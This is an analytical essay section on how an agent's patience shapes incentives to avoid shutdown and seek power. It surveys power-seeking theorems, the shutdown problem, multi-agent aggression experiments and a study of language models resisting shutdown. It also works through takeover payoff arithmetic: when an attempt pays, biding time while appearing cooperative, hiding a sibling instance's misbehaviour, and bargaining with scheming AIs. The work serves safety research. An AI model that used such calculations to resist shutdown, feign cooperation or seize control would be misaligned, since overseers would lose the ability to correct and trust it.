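The models of war assume a rival worth removing. Researchers in reinforcement learning have asked more generally whether an agent with almost any goal would keep its options open and avoid shutdown even without a rival. The answer depends partly on the discount factor δ, because most options take time to use.

### Power as average value

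*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent in a world with a finite number of states, such as the squares of a maze. At each step the agent takes an action that moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. A reward function assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives for each step it spends there. Changing the reward function changes the agent's goal but leaves the world the same.

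They define the power of a state *s* as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there if it acted perfectly:

power(*s*) = (1 − δ)/δ × average of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V(*s*) is the highest discounted return the agent can get starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and has no control over that reward. The factor (1 − δ)/δ turns the total into an average per step, so that power does not grow merely because the horizon does. For example, a reward of 1 at every later step has a discounted total of δ/(1 − δ), which the factor turns back into 1.

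### A dead end and a junction

Suppose an agent must choose between a dead end, where it will stay forever, and a junction, from which it moves to one of three rooms and stays there. Each of these five places has a reward drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

The dead end's power is 0.5, the average of one random reward. The junction's power is 0.75, the average of the highest of three such rewards. The agent's choice depends on δ, although neither power value does.

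Suppose the rewards are 0.6 for the dead end, 0.3 for the junction and 0.9 for the best room. At δ = 0.01, the dead end is worth 0.61 and the junction 0.31, so the agent takes the dead end. At δ = 0.99, the dead end is worth 60 and the junction 89.4, so it takes the junction. The agent's choice switches at δ = 0.5.

Over all possible rewards, the chance that the junction is the better choice is 1/2 + δ/4. The last column of the table gives the chance for a junction that leads to 99 rooms instead of three.

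| δ | Junction better, 3 rooms | Junction better, 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 98.5% |

An impatient agent prefers the junction for about half of goals, because it compares only the rewards of the two places it could go next. A patient agent prefers the junction for about three goals in four when it leads to three rooms, and for nearly every goal when it leads to 99.

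Patience can also change a state's power if its options are further away. If a corridor with its own random reward lay between the junction and the rooms, the junction's power would be about 0.5 when δ is near 0 and about 0.75 when δ is near 1.

### Which results need δ close to 1

Turner and colleagues prove some results for every δ and others only for δ = 1.

At every δ, a state tends to have more power than another if its options include a copy of the other state's options. An action that keeps more options open in this sense also tends to be the best one. But the copy has to match step for step. At the junction it doesn't, because the agent can settle in the dead end after one step but in a room only after two. If the agent could also stay at the junction, the match would exist and the result would apply at every δ. Turner and colleagues concede that real environments rarely have such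 exact symmetries.

The results for δ = 1 need much looser matches, because the agent compares only long-run average rewards and ignores anything temporary, including how many steps it takes to reach a room. States that lead to more long-run outcomes tend to have more power, and the best plan tends to end in the larger set of outcomes. The best plan therefore tends to avoid any single state that the agent can never leave, and shutdown is usually such a state. In Pac-Man, for example, death leads to one "game over" screen, while survival leaves thousands of outcomes open. An agent with δ = 1 would avoid dying under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

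Only part of this carries over to a δ slightly below 1. Power changes smoothly with δ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at δ = 1 also does so when δ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding result for the agent's best choice to future work, and they do not say how close δ must be to 1.

In these results, an agent "tends" to do something if it does so under most arrangements of the rewards. Any five different rewards can be assigned to the five places in the example in 120 ways. If δ is close enough to 1, the agent goes to the junction in 90 of them and to the dead end in 30. The theorems weight all 120 arrangements equally, but developers do not choose rewards at random. A developer who wanted an agent to shut down on request would try to choose one of the 30 that send it to the dead end.

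An action that leads to more power can also be the wrong choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues construct a small world in which one action leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and another to a state with a power of 0.67, yet the first action is best for only a third of random reward functions.

These theorems assume an agent that always acts perfectly and sees the whole state of its world, and they do not describe how training would produce one. They also cover only a single agent, so the claim that matters most for people, that the best plans tend to gather resources at other agents' expense when δ is close to 1, is a conjecture. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that avoiding shutdown falls well short of disempowering people. The argument would imply disempowerment only if an agent regarded fully disempowering humanity as necessary to stay running.

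### Agents that learn their goals

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider how training affects power-seeking. They suppose that an agent learns a goal consistent with everything it encountered in training, then reaches an unfamiliar state where it can either shut down or continue. Many goals fit the training equally well but differ in how they rank outcomes in unfamiliar states.

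An agent's goal might give it a reward of 0.9 per step for being shut down and 0.4 per step for staying in some other state, which makes shutdown the best choice. A goal with these two rewards swapped fits the training just as well, because the agent never visited either state during training. If the other state takes five steps longer to reach, with no reward on the way, an agent with the swapped goal and discount factor δ prefers that state when 0.9 × δ⁵ is more than 0.4, which means a δ above 0.85. A less patient agent still shuts down. With nine such states, each goal that favours shutdown can be swapped into nine equally likely goals that don't, so a patient enough agent would accept shutdown at most one time in ten.

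The weak point is the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares it to supposing that a person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes might be as likely as not to steal an albino snake the first time they see one. Trained models recognise what situations have in common, so a model that learned to honour shutdown requests in training would probably honour many unfamiliar ones too, however high its δ. This is a strong objection to the calculated odds, but a weaker one to the worry behind them, since a model with little experience of shutdown requests has less to generalise from.

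### What a patient agent would give up to stay running

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley studies the preferences of an imagined agent with a shutdown button that people can press and the agent can tamper with. He proves that the more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to influence the button.

The proof needs only some conditions on the agent's preferences, not a discount factor. The agent's preference between two options must not depend on what else is on offer. It must be indifferent between two runs that achieve the same at every step and end in shutdown at the same time. Its preferences must be transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. They must also be complete, so for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

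Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Compare three runs:

- **A:** 50 facts, then shutdown.
- **B:** no facts, then 101 facts, then shutdown.
- **C:** 50 facts, then no facts, then shutdown.

The agent cares only about facts, so it is indifferent between A and C. If it is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first, it prefers B to C. It therefore prefers B to A, so it will give up 50 facts to postpone shutdown by one step. For an exponential discounter, a discount factor δ of about 0.5 is enough.

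The amount the agent would sacrifice to stay on grows quickly with its patience. If it could discover 100 facts at every later step, staying on would be worth 100δ/(1 − δ) facts to it. To stop people pressing the button, it would sacrifice up to 100 facts at δ = 0.5, 900 at δ = 0.9, and 9,900 at δ = 0.99. Saklakov's model of confrontation contains the same trade. Thornley's theorem covers far more kinds of agent, including those that would rather be off and will give something up to have someone press the button.

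Developers could respond by making the agent impatient. If tampering with the button used up resources worth 500 facts, an agent with δ = 0.8 would leave it alone, because staying on is worth only 400 facts to it. But Thornley argues that patience also helps make an agent useful. An agent that would not give up 50 facts now for 101 at the next step could hardly carry out a research project. Impatience therefore works as a safeguard only while developers can ensure that tampering would use up more than staying on is worth to the agent, and staying on becomes worth more as the agent becomes more capable.

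Training the agent to dislike tampering has a related weakness, because developers can penalise only the methods they think of. An agent can interfere with a button by blocking it, misleading people, recruiting another agent or building a decoy. A patient agent has more reason to spend time finding a method the developers missed.

Thorstad objects that the theorems leave out the request to stop. His dog likes to eat foul things off the pavement but drops them when told to. Similarly, an agent that wants to keep working may also want to stop when asked, because it cares what people want or takes the request as a sign that something is wrong. Thornley thinks developers cannot yet be confident that they can train an agent to want this. The disagreement is about how far a trained agent would adopt people's wishes. If it adopted none of them, the request would have no effect, and the link between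 patience and tampering would stand.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley avoids the problem by dropping the condition that preferences be complete. To see why, suppose the fact-finding agent prefers more facts to fewer, from none to five, in both short and long runs. There are six possible short runs and six long ones, making 36 pairs. An agent with complete preferences can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, because adding a fact to either run breaks the indifference. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one length of run and so has a reason to influence the button.

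Thornley instead wants an agent that ranks runs of the same length but has no preference between runs of different lengths. The agent could be patient within a run, giving up facts early to find more later, without preferring a longer run. A follow-up post, also called *The Shutdown Problem*, proposes a way to train such an agent. Developers adjust the reward so that the agent does best by choosing at random between lengths, which they take as a sign that it has no preference between them.

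Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tried this in 2026 with agents that collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button delays shutdown. They scored the agents on how evenly they chose between episode lengths, and on the share of available coins they collected given the length they ended up with. Thorstad reports that the agents came close to the best possible score on both.

Thorstad also points out that the second score ignores the coins an agent loses by choosing shorter runs. If a short run has time for one coin and a long run for two, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects two coins. An agent with no preference between lengths presses it half the time and averages 1.5, yet both get a perfect score. If the long run offered 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5. Thorstad considers this too large a loss when the danger is unproven. Choosing at random is also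 a safety problem, since the agent still delays its own shutdown half the time in this game.

### Aggression in Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind varied the discount factor directly in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). They trained pairs of agents in two games on a grid. Each agent learned by Q-learning, as the pricing programs did, but used a small neural network to estimate the value of each move. δ was usually 0.99 per step, and each episode lasted 1,000 steps.

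In Gathering, two agents collect apples, which are worth 1 each and regrow some time after being picked. Agents can also fire a beam that removes the other player from the game for a while after two hits. This earns the shooter nothing directly but leaves it alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often agents fired. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one catches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Hunting alone is the uncooperative behaviour in this game.

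Agents with a higher δ were less cooperative in both games. They fired more often in Gathering and hunted alone more often in Wolfpack.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that the benefit of firing in Gathering comes late. Suppose an agent collects apples at a steady rate, loses five steps of picking while it aims, and then collects at twice that rate for the 25 steps its rival is away. Firing is worthwhile only if δ is above about 0.87. Even at a high δ, the aggression disappeared where apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, because removing the rival gained the agent nothing.

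They offer no similar explanation for the Wolfpack result, which is puzzling. A wolf that has found the prey can catch it now or wait for its partner and a larger reward. If catching it alone gives 1 and waiting ten steps gives 2, an agent with δ = 0.99 should wait and an agent with δ = 0.9 should not, so patience should favour the joint hunt. But δ may also change how easily a network learns, so a wolf with a longer horizon might do worse at hunting together, which is the harder skill. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

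Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. In each game, the extra capacity helped agents learn the harder behaviour. A more capable agent may therefore become more or less cooperative, depending on whether cooperation is the harder behaviour to learn.

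These results are consistent with the theory of repeated games, in which patience supports cooperation because betrayal brings punishment. The agents in Gathering chose each move from their current view of the grid, with no record of what the other had done, so they could not hold fire on condition that the other did too. The pricing programs could see recent prices, and they learned to punish. Without a memory of past dealings, patient agents can still gain later from aggression, but there is little threat of punishment to deter them.

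### Newer experiments

Two small games are very little evidence about the agents companies now build, and recent experiments with language models mostly provide indirect evidence. Some vary δ to make agents more efficient. *IterResearch* (2025) trained a research agent with a δ of 0.995 per step, which shortened its average run by 5.7%. With that δ, an early step in a successful five-step run gets about 8% more credit than the same step in a successful 20-step run. *ProCredit* (2026) also found that discounting shortened runs on both easy and hard tasks, though one variant that discounted only some training examples left a smaller model almost unchanged.

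A shorter run gives an agent less time to gather resources. But discounting also discourages harmless turns, such as asking a person for permission, so run length is a poor measure of power-seeking.

Other experiments measure shutdown avoidance but compare models and instructions instead of discount factors. In a 2026 study that Thorstad examines, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88–95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in the three models they tested by explaining how to comply. These large changes from a few words suggest that unclear instructions explain much of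 the resistance, and they are little evidence of a settled wish to keep running.

Experimenters could run a more direct test on Cullen and colleagues' grid by training ordinary agents that differ only in δ and recording how often each presses the button that delays shutdown. If pressing it meant giving up one coin at the first step to collect two at the fifth, agents should start to press at a δ of about 0.84. Experimenters could then raise the number of coins an agent must give up, to test whether more patient agents will give up more coins to delay shutdown, as Thornley's theorem predicts.

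## Which effect of patience is stronger

An AI that weighs cooperating against taking control compares three payoffs. Let *c* be what it gets in each period while it cooperates, *x* what it gets in the period when it stops cooperating, and *y* what it expects to get in each period after that. If it stops cooperating by attempting a takeover that might fail, *y* is the chance of success multiplied by the gain. The rule below and its examples are original arithmetic and do not come from a published model.

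Cooperating for ever is worth c/(1 − δ), and breaking is worth x + δy/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that breaking pays when

(1 − δ)x + δy > c

The left side is a weighted average of *x* and *y*, with all the weight on *x* when δ = 0 and almost all of it on *y* when δ is close to 1. A more patient agent puts more weight on *y* and less on *x*, so the effect of patience depends on which of them is larger than *c*.

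If breaking brings a quick gain and a lasting loss (*x* above *c*, *y* below it), patience supports cooperation. If an early loss buys a lasting gain (*x* below *c*, *y* above it), patience favours control. When *x* and *y* are both above *c*, the AI breaks at any δ, and when both are below *c* it never does. In the mixed cases its choice switches at

δ = (c − x)/(y − x)

In the prisoner's dilemma, c = 3, x = 5 and y = 1, so the best choice switches at a discount factor of 1/2, and a player less patient than that betrays. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, armed rivals get 20 each per period by settling. If they fight, each expects 5 in that period and 50 per period afterwards, from an even chance of winning 100 per period. The best choice switches at a discount factor of 15/45 = 1/3, and a rival more patient than that fights.

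The games differ most in *y*. In the prisoner's dilemma, a betrayed player can still punish the betrayer, which keeps *y* down to 1, while a defeated rival is gone. Similarly, patience restrains the superintelligence in Thompson's model because people stop producing once it takes everything.

Economists and AI researchers have long compared trade with force without including time. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, present one such model, which predicts that intelligent agents will trade and cooperate only while that yields more than taking resources by force. Adding time splits the yield from force into *x* and *y*, and δ determines the weight of each.

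### When a takeover might fail

Suppose an AI gets 1 per period by cooperating. If it attempts a takeover, it uses up resources worth 5 in the first period. It then gets 10 per period if the attempt succeeds, and nothing if it fails, because people shut it down. With a 30% chance of success, *y* is 3, and attempting a takeover has a higher expected value than cooperating at any δ above 6/8, or 0.75.

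| Chance of success | y | δ above which the attempt pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | Never pays |
| 10% | 1 | Never pays |
| 20% | 2 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.43 |

If the chance of success is below 10%, even an AI that cared only about the very long run would expect to gain less from trying to take control than from cooperating.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that AIs which might overpower humanity, but could not count on doing so, are less threatening than the analysis of very powerful AIs suggests, because poor odds reduce both their motive to fight and their chance of winning. In the example, safeguards that cut the odds from 30% to 9% would remove the danger altogether, since the AI would no longer try. This depends on the AI judging its odds correctly. If it wrongly believed it had a 30% chance,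 it would still attack, and would usually lose.

Shulman's comparison also includes what the AI gets if it fails. Suppose people let a failed rebel keep its old payoff of 1. An attempt with a 5% chance of success would then have a *y* of 0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45, and would be worthwhile at any δ above 0.93. An AI has a reason to hold back only if failure leaves it worse off than cooperating would. People can widen that difference by punishing failed attempts or by treating cooperative AIs better.

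### Delay, growth and better odds later

A takeover may take many periods. If the AI gets *x* in each of the first *D* periods and *y* only after that, δ^D replaces δ in the rule. At a 30% chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile only for an AI with a δ above 0.94 if the takeover lasts 5 periods, 0.97 if it lasts 10 and 0.997 if it lasts 100. Anything that delays the benefits of control therefore deters all but the most patient AIs. A slower takeover also gives people more time to respond, which lowers its chance of success.

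Growth has the opposite effect. Suppose the gains from control grow by 5% per period while the pay for cooperating stays at 1. An attempt with an 8% chance of success, which no amount of patience could justify before, becomes worthwhile at any δ above about 0.91, because the growing gains eventually outweigh the fixed pay. If the AI's pay also grows at 5%, attempts with less than a 10% chance of success are again never worthwhile. Giving a cooperative AI a share of growth may therefore matter more than the size of its starting pay.

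The rule also treats the choice as now or never. Saklakov justifies this for his model, where the attempt always succeeds and the agent loses the same amount whenever it makes the attempt, so an agent with a reason to fight should do so immediately. He notes that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made the agent more capable.

Suppose the AI in the example has a 30% chance of success now and will have a 50% chance from the next period on. At δ = 0.9, attempting now is worth an average of 2.2 per period, waiting one period and then attempting is worth 3.7, and cooperating for ever is worth 1. The AI therefore waits, and during that period it looks just like an AI that has chosen to cooperate. An AI with δ = 0.5 would cooperate for ever. So if both AIs are becoming more capable, good behaviour is weaker evidence of lasting cooperation from the patient one than from the impatient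 one.

The AI might not wait if it risked being replaced in the meantime. If developers had more than about a 42% chance of replacing it before the next period, it would do better to attack immediately, despite the poorer odds.

### Takeovers within one episode

The rule also applies to an AI that cares about nothing after the current episode. Suppose it counts every period within the episode equally, the episode lasts *N* periods, and the attempt takes one. The attempt is then worthwhile when −5 + 3(*N* − 1) is more than *N*, so when the episode lasts more than four periods. Four periods is also the effective horizon at the earlier threshold of 0.75, because the time left in the episode has the same effect here as patience does elsewhere.

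With these payoffs, a takeover that took a week would be worthwhile for the AI in any episode longer than four weeks, and one that took five minutes would be worthwhile in any longer than twenty minutes. This depends on how long the AI thinks the episode is, which Redwood Research calls a key question about the risk from reward-seekers.

An AI that cares only about reward on the current episode has no reason to bide its time, which helps developers. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own weights and training inside an isolated container. An AI that cares only about current reward should set its reward to the maximum, even if it understands that the developers may then decide not to deploy it. A patient misaligned AI should decline, because it values deployment more than one episode's reward.

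The test works only if the AI believes the offer. It might suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away. Redwood Research warns that training directly against these tests may teach the AI not to believe them. Developers who keep rejecting AIs that fail could also end up with a patient AI that passes.

### Replacement risk

So far the AI could count on cooperating for ever, but developers replace their models regularly. Let *q* be the replacement risk per period. For an AI that cooperates, it lowers the discount factor from δ to δ(1 − q), so cooperating is worth only c/(1 − δ(1 − q)). If it takes control, nobody is left to replace it, and the value of its later payoffs does not change. Breaking then pays when

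(1 − δ)x + δy > c × (1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − q))

The fraction on the right is 1 when there is no replacement risk, and about 0.09 when δ = 0.99 and the risk is 10% per period. The table gives the value *y* must exceed for control to be worthwhile when the AI gets nothing in the period of the break (x = 0).

| δ | No replacement risk | 1% per period | 10% per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00c | 1.98c | 1.82c |
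| 0.9 | 1.11c | 1.02c | 0.58c |
| 0.99 | 1.01c | 0.51c | 0.09c |

Without replacement risk, even a very patient AI would take control only if that yielded more than cooperating. With a 10% risk, an AI with δ = 0.99 would take control even if that yielded only a tenth as much as cooperating, while the risk makes little difference to an AI with δ = 0.5. The risk matters more to a patient AI because it values the distant future more, and it can lose that future to replacement only if it cooperates.

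The risk of being replaced also makes low odds of success less of a deterrent to attempts to take control. With a 10% risk of replacement, an attempt with a 5% chance of success, which would otherwise never be worthwhile, becomes worthwhile at any δ above about 0.96.

Saklakov's paper contains the closest published version of this rule. In his model, control yields the same reward per period as cooperating, so the agent's only reason to confront people is to avoid shutdown. If the chance of shutdown is 1% per step and confronting people loses the agent only one step's reward, it confronts them at any δ above about 0.91. An agent with δ = 0.99 would accept a loss of up to about 49 steps' reward to gain control. With δ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, an agent would accept a loss of at most about 3.7 steps' reward.

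Saklakov then considers how people would respond. If the agent has nothing to lose by fighting and people know it, they should shut it down first, so he concludes that no stable peace exists. He treats the chance of shutdown as fixed and mentions only in passing that an agent expecting people to act has even more reason to fight. In his formula, an agent with δ = 0.9 would give up 3.7 steps' reward to fight when the shutdown chance is 10%, 5.4 when it is 20% and 7.2 when it is 50%. If people protect themselves by shutting AIs down more readily, the remaining AIs become more willing to resist, unless the change also lowers their odds of winning.

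Several things can stop the risk of replacement from favouring control. One is that the AI's successors may share its goals. If a successor achieved 80% of what the AI would have achieved for those goals, then at δ = 0.99 and a 10% replacement risk, control would have to yield about 0.83c instead of 0.09c. A successor with exactly the same goals would bring the figure back to 1.01c, because the AI would lose nothing by being replaced.

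The AI's idea of itself matters for the same reason. Forethought distinguishes instances that care only about themselves from instances that care equally about resources going to any instance with the same weights. The first kind would see the end of a conversation, which may be minutes away, as its replacement, while the second would see only the retirement of the whole model that way. Caring about other instances therefore makes honest work more valuable, though it also gives the instances a common interest in a takeover.

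Control may be no safer than cooperation. If a rival AI or a human counter-attack had the same 10% chance of overthrowing the AI in each period, its later gains from control would shrink along with its wages, and control would again have to yield 1.01c. The result therefore depends heavily on Saklakov's assumption that the victor is safe forever.

The risk may also depend on how the AI behaves. If good work lowered the risk from 10% to 1%, the yield that an AI with δ = 0.99 would need from control would rise from 0.09c to 0.51c. Redwood Research describes an extreme case, an "influence-seeker", which wants above all to keep influencing how the AI behaves and would give up reward to do so. It has a strong reason to look cooperative for as long as that keeps it in use. It might also hide faults. In Redwood Research's example, an influence-seeker monitoring another instance of itself doesn't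 report that instance's misbehaviour, because a report could lead developers to withdraw them both.

### Agents that can run out of resources

In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can prevent its own termination. It has a budget that rises with each gain and falls with each loss, and it must stop when the budget reaches zero. The agent maximises its total reward over a fixed number of rounds, with no built-in attitude to risk.

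In one example, an AI assistant tries to satisfy a user who will leave when their accumulated satisfaction reaches zero. Asking for more detail always adds 1. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of adding 10 and a 10% chance of subtracting 20. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of adding 10 and a 5% chance of subtracting 100. The moderate answer has the highest average gain, at 7, compared with 4.5 for the very detailed answer and 1 for asking.

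Now suppose the user's satisfaction stands at 10 and one round remains. The assistant can lose at most 10, because the conversation ends there. The moderate answer is then worth 9 − 1 = 8 and the detailed answer 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, so the assistant chooses the detailed answer, which might do serious harm. With the same satisfaction but many rounds ahead, it asks for more detail until satisfaction is high enough to risk the moderate answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of both results, in which an agent with few resources is cautious over a long horizon and reckless over a short one.

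They call the reckless side "limited liability", after the rule that shareholders of a failed company do not owe its debts. Raising the penalty for the worst outcome from 100 to 1,000 would not change the assistant's last choice, because it still could not lose more than 10. The designer has to raise the reward for the safe action instead.

An AI that considers a takeover may have limited liability too. In the earlier example, it lost 5 by making the attempt, five times what it earned in a period. If it had no savings and would be shut down anyway, *x* could be no worse than 0, and an attempt with a 30% chance of success would be worthwhile at any δ above 1/3 instead of 0.75. Giving an AI something to lose, such as a deposit that it forfeits if it rebels, restores part of that loss.

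Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that patience makes an agent cautious, but this depends on their assumption that the agent's own losses end its run, so that it survives by behaving carefully. An AI that developers will replace however well it works cannot protect itself this way, so patience gives it no such reason for caution. Their proofs also assume a single resource and an agent that knows all the odds and plans perfectly. They therefore show what incentives an AI would face, but a real one might respond to them differently.

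### Diminishing returns and risk aversion

The rule counts a gain of 10 as ten times as good as a gain of 1. An agent with diminishing returns values each further unit less, and is therefore averse to risk, which weakens the case for a gamble on a huge prize. Forethought proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that people could pay misaligned ones not to rebel. Its running example is an AI that values wealth of *w* dollars at

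u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Here *w* includes future payments at their discounted present value. On this scale $100 is worth 0.63, $394 is worth 0.98, and the whole universe is worth 1. A 50% chance of taking over the universe is worth 0.5, and a 51% chance of receiving $394 is worth very slightly more, so the AI accepts the offer. If the AI thought payment was 90% likely, $82 would be enough. No sum is enough once the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay.

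For this AI, patience does almost nothing to raise the value of taking control, because the prize is so large that even discounting it by 99.9% leaves its value at 1. Patience does reduce the payment needed for cooperation. Forethought calculates that at a discount rate of 10% a year, a promise to pay after five years must be about $633 to match $394 now, compared with about $413 at a rate of 1% and about $3,000 at a rate of 50%. The equivalent wage falls from 10 cents a day at a rate of 10% to about 1 cent at a rate of 1%. Patience therefore makes it cheaper to get a strongly risk-averse AI to cooperate.

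An AI with no risk aversion and the same odds would demand more than half the universe. Forethought also describes an intermediate case, an AI that is 10,000 times less risk-averse than its main example and almost neutral about bets of $1,000. This AI would demand about $3.94 million, equivalent to a wage of roughly $1,000 a day at a 10% discount rate, which could still be good value for the work of a superintelligence.

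The difference also appears in smaller bargains. Suppose a task, such as settling a conjecture that matters for safety, would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. Forethought estimates that a risk-neutral AI would require almost 2% of the universe to do the task, while the risk-averse one would require $1.99.

Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. An AI could either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. The AI in the main example cooperates, but a much more risk-averse one steals, because it cares mostly about getting some money, not how much.

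Patience might also weaken risk aversion. Someone who refuses a single coin toss to win $200 or lose $100 may accept a hundred such tosses, since an overall loss is then very unlikely. A patient AI expects to face many gambles, so it might conclude that it should stop being cautious. Forethought recommends the formula above partly because it avoids this problem. An agent that follows the formula exactly and would refuse each of a set of independent gambles on its own would also refuse all of them together.

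It is much less certain whether developers could train this preference into an AI. They can offer only small gambles in training, far smaller than a chance to take over the world. Forethought reports that in its initial experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. Those experiments only described gambles to the models, so they are weak evidence of how an AI would act if it had a real opportunity. An AI that already had large ambitions and understood its training could also fake risk aversion until it was free to act.

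### Payment now or a promise later

People can change the AI's choice by raising *c*. For the takeover attempt with a 30% chance of success, the lowest wage that keeps the AI cooperating is 8δ − 5 per period if there is no replacement risk. If the AI might be replaced, the wage also has to make up for the periods after replacement, when the AI would no longer receive it.

| δ | Wage needed, no replacement risk | Wage needed, 10% risk per period |
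|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.99 | 2.9 | 32 |

The most patient AI needs a wage of 32 per period, more than three times the full prize of a successful takeover, and no sensible employer would pay that. The wage goes back to 2.9 if the pay continues after the AI is replaced, for instance by going to a fund that promotes the AI's goals whether or not that model is still running. Redwood's proposal of a foundation that serves the AI's interests has this advantage, though it works only for an AI that cares about what happens after it is replaced.

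Whether developers pay an AI now or promise to pay it later should also depend on its patience. An AI with δ = 0.5 would want 1,024 times as much to wait ten periods, compared with about 2.9 times as much for one with δ = 0.9 and 1.1 times for one with δ = 0.99. Developers can therefore win over an impatient AI only by paying it immediately or very soon, while a patient AI that believes their promise would value a later payment almost as much as an immediate one.

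A lump sum paid now cannot secure an AI's good behaviour next month, because once the AI has spent the money, it has nothing left to lose. Forethought suggests a lump sum now for a single act, such as revealing misalignment; a wage for continuing work; and a later lump sum for work that nobody can yet evaluate, such as alignment research.

Whether developers keep a promise to an AI also depends on their own patience. Suppose the AI's work brings them a benefit *b* per period, and they owe it *w* per period. If they stop paying, they keep *b* once and the AI stops working. By the rule, keeping the promise is in their interest when their δ is at least w/b. A δ of 1/3 is enough if they owe a third of the benefit, but they need a δ of 0.97 if they owe 97% of it. Smaller promises are easier to believe because developers gain less by breaking them. Forethought makes a similar point about risk-averse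 AIs, whose price is low enough for developers to build up a long record of paying.

It also lists reasons why an AI might not believe an offer. Developers control almost everything the AI sees, so they could fake the evidence of their honesty. Developers and users will probably make fake offers as tests or tricks. And if AI transforms society within a few years, a promise made before the change may mean little after it, especially a promise of late payment. Forethought's suggested remedies include personal promises, company honesty policies, charitable trusts, and legal rights for AIs to own property and make contracts.

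Rival people or AIs can also win over a patient reward-seeker with distant promises if they look likely to deliver. A strongly risk-averse AI is harder to bribe. If it thinks the developers have a 51% chance of paying it $394 and a rival has at most a 50% chance of paying, it stays with the developers even if the rival offers the whole universe.

### Deals with AIs that cannot yet win

The AIs most worth bargaining with may be those too weak to take over. Summarising Redwood Research's proposal, Buck Shlegeris writes that AIs powerful enough to take over probably won't want a deal. Early schemers, which are misaligned AIs that already conspire against their developers but have no reasonable chance of winning, may have no better option than a deal. In the rule's terms, their *y* is below *c*, so a modest improvement in *c* or a small fall in the odds is enough.

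Redwood Research opens with a scenario set in March 2028, in which a company has automated all of its software engineering. Its safety team is preparing for a more capable successor without knowing whether the present model is scheming, which the model could tell them. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* imagines a similar company that catches a model trying to smuggle out a copy of itself, and is lucky to catch it. Because scheming is hard to detect, the AI has valuable information to offer in a deal.

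It is unusually hard, however, to get an AI to confess in exchange for a reward, because a confession invites the developers to shut it down or retrain it. An AI that confesses will almost certainly be replaced, so wages are worthless to it and it has to trust others to keep a promise after it has gone. A commenter on the proposal adds that an AI might avoid thinking about the offer for fear that developers would read its reasoning, and suggests letting it consider the deal in a demonstrably private scratchpad. The same commenter thinks the case for offering deals is extremely strong, because a schemer that gains less and less from extra resources at the scale of the universe would settle for a tiny fraction of all future resources.

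The developers' incentive to pay is also weak here, because once they have heard the confession, paying gains them nothing more from that AI. Their reason to pay is that other AIs will hear how they treated this one. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* focuses on deals that a few developers, safety researchers or independent funders could arrange on their own, and for simplicity does not assume repeated dealings with the same AI. It says that repetition can change the structure of the game but that many of the barriers would probably remain. In a one-off deal, the AI's patience matters only through the delay before payment. The threat of losing later trades, which supports cooperation in repeated games, is absent unless later AIs learn from the result.

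### AIs that are not single maximisers

Every calculation in this section treats the AI as one agent that adds up discounted payoffs and picks the larger total. A common defence of this assumption is that any other agent could be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader could charge it a small fee to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, leaving it with what it started with and less money. Advanced AIs would avoid such losses, the argument goes, so they must act as though they maximise expected utility.

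In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) sets out this argument and concludes that it fails. He recommends working with several models of advanced AI instead of relying on one. His conclusion allows for agents like Thornley's, which have no preference between runs of different lengths. The rule would give the wrong answer for such an agent, because the agent could value later payoffs highly and still be unwilling to give up anything for a longer run.

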